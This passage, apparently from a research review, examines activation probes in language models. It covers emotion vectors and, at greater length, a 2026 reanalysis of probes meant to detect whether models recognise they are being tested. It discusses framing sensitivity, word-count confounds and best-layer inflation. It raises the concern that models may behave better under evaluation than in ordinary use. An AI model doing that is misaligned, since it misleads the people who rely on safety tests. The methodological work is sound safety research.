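Anisotropy has a strong negative rank correlation with the number of parameters (−0.82). But the twelve models are six base models and their instruct versions, so they provide fewer than twelve independent data points. Among the six base models, the correlation is −0.89, with a p-value of about 0.03. Nearly all of this correlation comes from differences between families. Between the two sizes of Llama, anisotropy is almost the same in the base models (0.649 and 0.642) and slightly higher in the larger instruct model. Because Jeong measured anisotropy on sentences such as "Today is Tuesday.",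 the trend describes the activation space in general, not emotion in particular.

The larger model's advantage depends heavily on the dataset. Without an instruction, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% accuracy on dialogues, compared with at most 71% on the 1B model. On tweets, the best accuracy was 82% for the 1B model and 81% for the 8B model. Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest that following the changing emotions of several speakers requires more parameters. But perfect accuracy on human conversations is suspicious, because people often disagree about emotion labels. The test set might contain lines from the same conversations as the training set, and a larger model's activations could make those lines easier to match. With probes for test awareness, a different prompt can reverse the size trend.

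### Mapping one model onto another

Emotion vectors from two models may look unrelated even when the models have the same number of dimensions, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. In the vision-language study, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL both have 4,096 numbers per token, but their vectors for the same emotion had cosines of about 0. The exception was Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, whose vectors from the same stories had cosines of 0.93–0.94, probably because InternVL3.5's language model is also based on Qwen3.

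To translate between the two models' coordinates, the researchers ran 3,000 images through both models and found the rotation (reflections were allowed) that brought the two sets of activations closest together. The images were either everyday photographs from ImageNet or neutral faces, so the fit used no emotion vectors or labels. They then applied the same rotation to Ministral-3's emotion vectors and added the results to Qwen3-VL while it judged the emotion in photographs of faces. The last column shows the average change in the log-probability of the added emotion.

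| Vectors added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with its own vectors | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1 | +4.96 |
| Ministral-3's, without a mapping | About 0 | About 0 |
| Ministral-3's, mapped with ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 |
| Ministral-3's, mapped with neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 |

A change of 3.33 makes the emotion word about 28 times as likely. The vectors were half as long as a typical activation, which is a strong intervention, but Ministral-3's unmapped vectors were just as long and had almost no effect. The two models therefore share some structure that affects how they label emotions, and a mapping learned from ordinary photographs is enough to reveal part of it.

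Fitting the rotation to the emotion vectors themselves would give much weaker evidence. With 4,096 dimensions and only six pairs of vectors, a rotation can bring almost any two sets close together. When the researchers replaced one model's vectors with random ones, the fit still gave an average cosine of about 0.87. They therefore also fitted the rotation to five emotions and tested it on the sixth. The cosine for the sixth emotion was about 0 with random vectors and averaged 0.31 with the real ones, ranging from 0.13 to 0.45 depending on the stories or images.

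## Probes for test awareness and the choice of prompt

When Jeong changed eight settings at once, two tables of emotion similarities from the same model barely agreed, and the comparison could not show which setting mattered. A study Noël published in August 2026 isolates one such choice, the wording of the prompts that define the concept. The concept is test awareness, or whether a text signals to a model that someone is testing it. Safety tests would be misleading if models behaved better in them than in ordinary use, so several groups have tried to measure test awareness from activations. They disagree about whether it grows with model size.

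### The probe and the disputed trend

Most of these studies use a probe from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). Its contrast set has about 200 questions that ask whether the model knows it is being tested. Each question appears twice, once answered with the letter for "yes" and once with the letter for "no". At each layer, the probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two versions at the answer letter.

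The researchers score a direction by running 400 other prompts through the model, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. They average each prompt's projections over its tokens and report the highest AUROC of any layer, which was 0.816 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the probe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that test awareness rises with model size as a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, then fell to 0.690 at 7B. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B.

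The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size is +0.60 for Chaudhary's 15 models. For Manek's 11 models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.55, but it weakens to about −0.2 without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma.

### Six framings of a test and six of ordinary use

Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, and six that present it as ordinary use, such as a private chat or a request from an app. The same task text followed each introduction. There are 36 ways to pair a test introduction with an ordinary one, and each pair gives its own direction. Noël built all 36 in four Qwen2.5 models (0.5B to 7B) and scored them on the same 400 prompts.

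The table shows three pairs that share one test framing, a trial under human oversight. Each score is the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service handling an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
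| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

All three ordinary framings tell the model that nobody is grading it, yet test awareness seems to increase with model size under the first and decrease under the third. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between model size and test awareness ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive in 21.

Both published correlations fall inside this range, but that is weak evidence by itself, because noise alone would produce much the same range. With only four models and normally distributed scores unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and the highest and lowest of 36 independent correlations would typically be about 0.95 and −0.95.

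A better test is whether a pair of framings gives the same trend on different prompts. Noël split the 400 prompts in half 20 times and calculated the 36 slopes separately on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts in each half. In these four models, the trend therefore depends largely on the framing and not on which prompts were in the scoring set.

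The directions also depend much more on the pair of framings than on the task texts. Two directions built with the same pair of framings from different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with about 0.37 for directions from different pairs. More task texts would make each direction more precise without bringing it closer to the others. Still, 0.37 is far above the roughly 0.03 typical of unrelated directions in the smallest model's 896 dimensions, so the framings have something in common.

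Noël repeated the test on two other model families. The correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 across four sizes of OLMo-2. But 83% of the OLMo-2 correlations were positive, so the upward trend there depends less on the wording.

Smaller differences in the prompt also affect the results. The blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* examines an instruction to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Nguyen and colleagues included this instruction when they built their directions but not when they scored the 400 prompts, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues included it both times. In Gemma 3, adding the instruction when building the direction lowered the 1B model's AUROC. In the 4B model, it raised the AUROC and moved the best layer from the first to one near the end.

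*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether probes could predict when a model would output a particular marker. Directions from four sets of contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, although one direction reached 0.931 on a single benchmark. Testing only on that benchmark would have made the direction look excellent.

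### Dividing up the variance

Schools have a similar problem with essay marks. A mark depends on the pupil, the examiner and the topic, and an examiner may like one pupil's style more than another's. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, to estimate how much each source contributes to the differences between marks. They can then predict how reliable an average over several examiners or topics would be.

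In Noël's study, the models correspond to the pupils, and the framings and test prompts correspond to the examiners and topics. Suppose two models had these scores under two framings.

| Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Large | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The large model averages 0.02 more than the small one across the two framings, which is the difference a researcher wants to measure. The second framing also averages 0.04 more than the first, but a shift that affects both models equally can't change their order. The order changes because the models respond differently to the framings, which is called an interaction between model and framing. The large model leads by 0.08 under the first framing and trails by 0.04 under the second.

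Let M be the variance of the models' true averages, F the variance from the interaction between model and framing, I the same for model and test prompt, and R whatever remains. For scores averaged over k framings and n groups of test prompts,

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

A reliability of 1 means the models would rank in the same order with any other acceptable framings and prompts, and 0 means the scores contain no information about that order. Researchers usually want at least 0.80.

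Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing, the reliability was 0.018. Adding test prompts raises it only to 0.021, because this doesn't reduce the variance from framing (F). Adding framings raises it towards a limit of 0.541, set by the interaction between model and test prompt.

We can use these figures to estimate the reliability for other numbers of framings. If M is 1, the denominator is 1/0.018 ≈ 55.6 with one framing and 1/0.541 ≈ 1.85 with an unlimited number. With k framings, the difference of about 53.7 is divided by k, so the reliability is about 1 / (1.85 + 53.7/k).

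| Framings | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.54 |

Repeating a measurement with the same prompt and model can hide how much the result depends on them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies generalizability theory to simulated AI ratings of language learners' writing. Repeated runs with one prompt and one AI model agreed at about 0.93, but reliability was 0.74 when other prompts and AI models counted as equally acceptable.

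### Where the advice to use nine framings comes from

Noël recommends about nine framings to reach 0.80, but nine give only about 0.13 by the calculation above. The recommendation uses a much larger variance between models than the measured one, inferred from the spread of published scores. Nine framings would be enough only if M were roughly 27 times as large as in the four Qwen2.5 models.

Noël calls this the charitable reading. It is probably too charitable, because each published score came from a single construction, so part of the spread in scores must come from the wording. But the OLMo-2 models differ more from one another, and their measured variance leads to a similar recommendation of ten framings.

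The figure of nine is also a number of pairs, each made up of a test framing and an ordinary framing. When the two are treated separately, the estimated number needed is 56 test framings. The 36 pairs reuse the same 12 introductions, so they contain less information than 36 pairs written independently. According to Noël, ignoring this reuse more than doubles the estimated reliability.

Published work still tends to rely on one set of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, builds its direction from 16 prompt pairs. If the pairs differ in wording, averaging over them may make the direction less dependent on any one phrase. But a single direction isn't enough to estimate how much the score would change with a different 16 pairs.

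### Are they framings of the same concept?

One could object that Noël's framings describe different situations. A model might reasonably represent an AI system being watched for misconduct differently from one answering questions for a public leaderboard. In a tutorial, Kishore makes this distinction for rating instructions, treating a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than another version of the same prompt. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data.

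Noël wrote all 12 framings alone and reports no such check. Some of the interaction between model and framing may therefore reflect real differences between concepts instead of measurement error. If so, the figures would understate reliability for a narrower concept, such as awareness of human oversight. Studies that build one direction from one kind of prompt and call it "evaluation awareness" would still have a problem, because that name doesn't specify which of the concepts they measured.

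### Word counts separate the scoring set

The 400 prompts used for scoring are also confounded, because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are free-form text. Words such as "choices" and "would" therefore identify the test prompts, while "write" and "message" identify the others. Noël trained a classifier on the counts of 725 words, without using a language model. On prompts left out of training, it separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with about 0.52 when the labels were shuffled.

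Nguyen and colleagues had also checked for surface clues. Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, well below the probe's 0.816, so they concluded that the probe was not exploiting spurious correlations. Noël found nearly the same value for length (0.595). But checking only length and special characters misses the strongest clues, which are in the vocabulary.

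This shows that a direction could score well by responding to the multiple-choice format, even if the model represented nothing about being tested. It does not show that counting words works better than the probe, because the word classifier was trained on this collection's labels, while the probe's direction came from other texts.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. The probe misclassified 94.5% of users' messages as tests after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats for both labels, the error rate fell to 7.2%.

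The second probe may have learned the context itself, as Devbunova interprets it, or it may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics. All the ordinary messages, rewritten or not, came from that one collection, while the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues (MuTual).

Sometimes a probe relies on a single label in the prompts. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe for awareness of monitoring whose AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author deleted one tag from the prompts. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference.

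### Picking the best layer

Reporting only the best layer inflates scores, and so does counting an AUROC of 0.4 as just as good as 0.6. If a direction's scores are pure noise and each group has 200 prompts, the AUROC at one layer has a standard deviation of about 0.029 and a median distance from 0.5 of 0.02. That median rises to 0.05 for the best of ten independent layers and 0.07 for the best of 45. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a model has fewer independent layers than total layers. Noël estimates that the models in Chaudhary's study have between 4 and 45 independent ones.

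Real directions with no relevant content separate the two groups of prompts much better than noise does, because the groups differ in many ways. In Noël's measurements, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, counting separation regardless of which group scored higher.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe with random ones, which had an AUROC of 0.517. But they tested the random probes at the layer where the real probe had done best out of 80, which they had chosen using the same 400 prompts. A fair comparison would use each random probe's best layer. If 0.517 is an average over several random probes, values above and below 0.5 may also have cancelled out.

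Noël's main control is a version of the shuffled-label control for directions. It takes Manek's contrast set, swaps the "yes" and "no" texts in a random selection of the pairs, and recomputes the direction, which removes its connection with test awareness. The best layer of such a direction reached 70–116% of the published value, depending on the model and the prompt format. (All these values are distances from 0.5.)

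The format matters because Manek's released code contains two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. The 0.5B model's published score is 0.211. The control averages 0.148 with the first format, two standard deviations below that score, and 0.206 with the second, almost equal to it. Of the four Qwen2.5 models, one scores clearly above the control with the first format, and two others do with the second. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 is below the control with both formats.

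The problem extends beyond test awareness. When Noël included directions for refusal (whether a model declines a harmful request), only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their control by two standard deviations.

### What survived the reanalysis

Chaudhary's upward trend remained after the one correction that Noël could apply, which was to subtract the score expected from choosing the best layer. This removed about 30% of the typical model's value, but the reduction was similar in small and large models, so the correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the shuffled-label control, a stronger test that requires running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

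The title's "predictably" is still too strong. A correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and with 15 models the 95% interval around 0.561 runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. Noël also found that two of the released score files appear to have layers and test prompts swapped, and that whether a published trend with model size is positive or negative depends on which order is correct.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models from their main analysis, partly because earlier work suggested that these models had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek checked the 11 models and found no sign that any had memorised the scoring prompts. Noël adds that memorisation should inflate the small models' scores under every framing, but small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under only 18 of the 36 framings.

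Manek's main finding held up less well. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer seemed to move from late in the small models to early in the large ones. But several layers often score nearly the same, so small changes in the data can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically ranged across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. The best layer may really shift with model size, but this measurement can't establish that it does.

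The early peak in Qwen 2.5 14B looks especially doubtful. The best layer was the first of 48, with an AUROC of 0.754. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention, so an activation at the first layer is just the embedding of one token. Since Manek built the direction from activations at the answer letter, it can reflect only the difference between the embeddings of "A" and "B", whatever the questions were about.

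Noël contacted both groups about the released files, but neither appears to have published a reply. A month later, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) cited the scaling result as established and did not mention Noël's study.

### Four models carry the main estimates

The figures of 0.8%, 0.018 and nine framings come from four models of one family. A variance estimated from four values is very uncertain, and Noël acknowledges that the numbers do not transfer to other families. A separate calculation used the same method for each family. The model's share of the variance was 0.8% in Qwen2.5, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and the reliability with one pair of framings was 0.012, 0.067 and 0.263, respectively. In every family, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models, and the reliability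 was far below 0.80.

Adding models does not necessarily make comparisons between model families more reliable. Noël estimated how well one pair of framings could compare different families, and the reliability was 0.00002 with seven models. It rose to 0.640 after Noël added three small SmolLM2 models. All three have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the analysis could not separate the effect of family from that of size, and Noël does not treat 0.640 as a genuine reliability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to five models' results on safety benchmarks and found a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

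Noël's study also examines only the score. The models may well represent whether someone is testing them, but Noël did not change their activations to find out. One could steer a model with directions from several framings and check whether they all change its behaviour in the same way. This would show whether the part these directions share affects what the model does.
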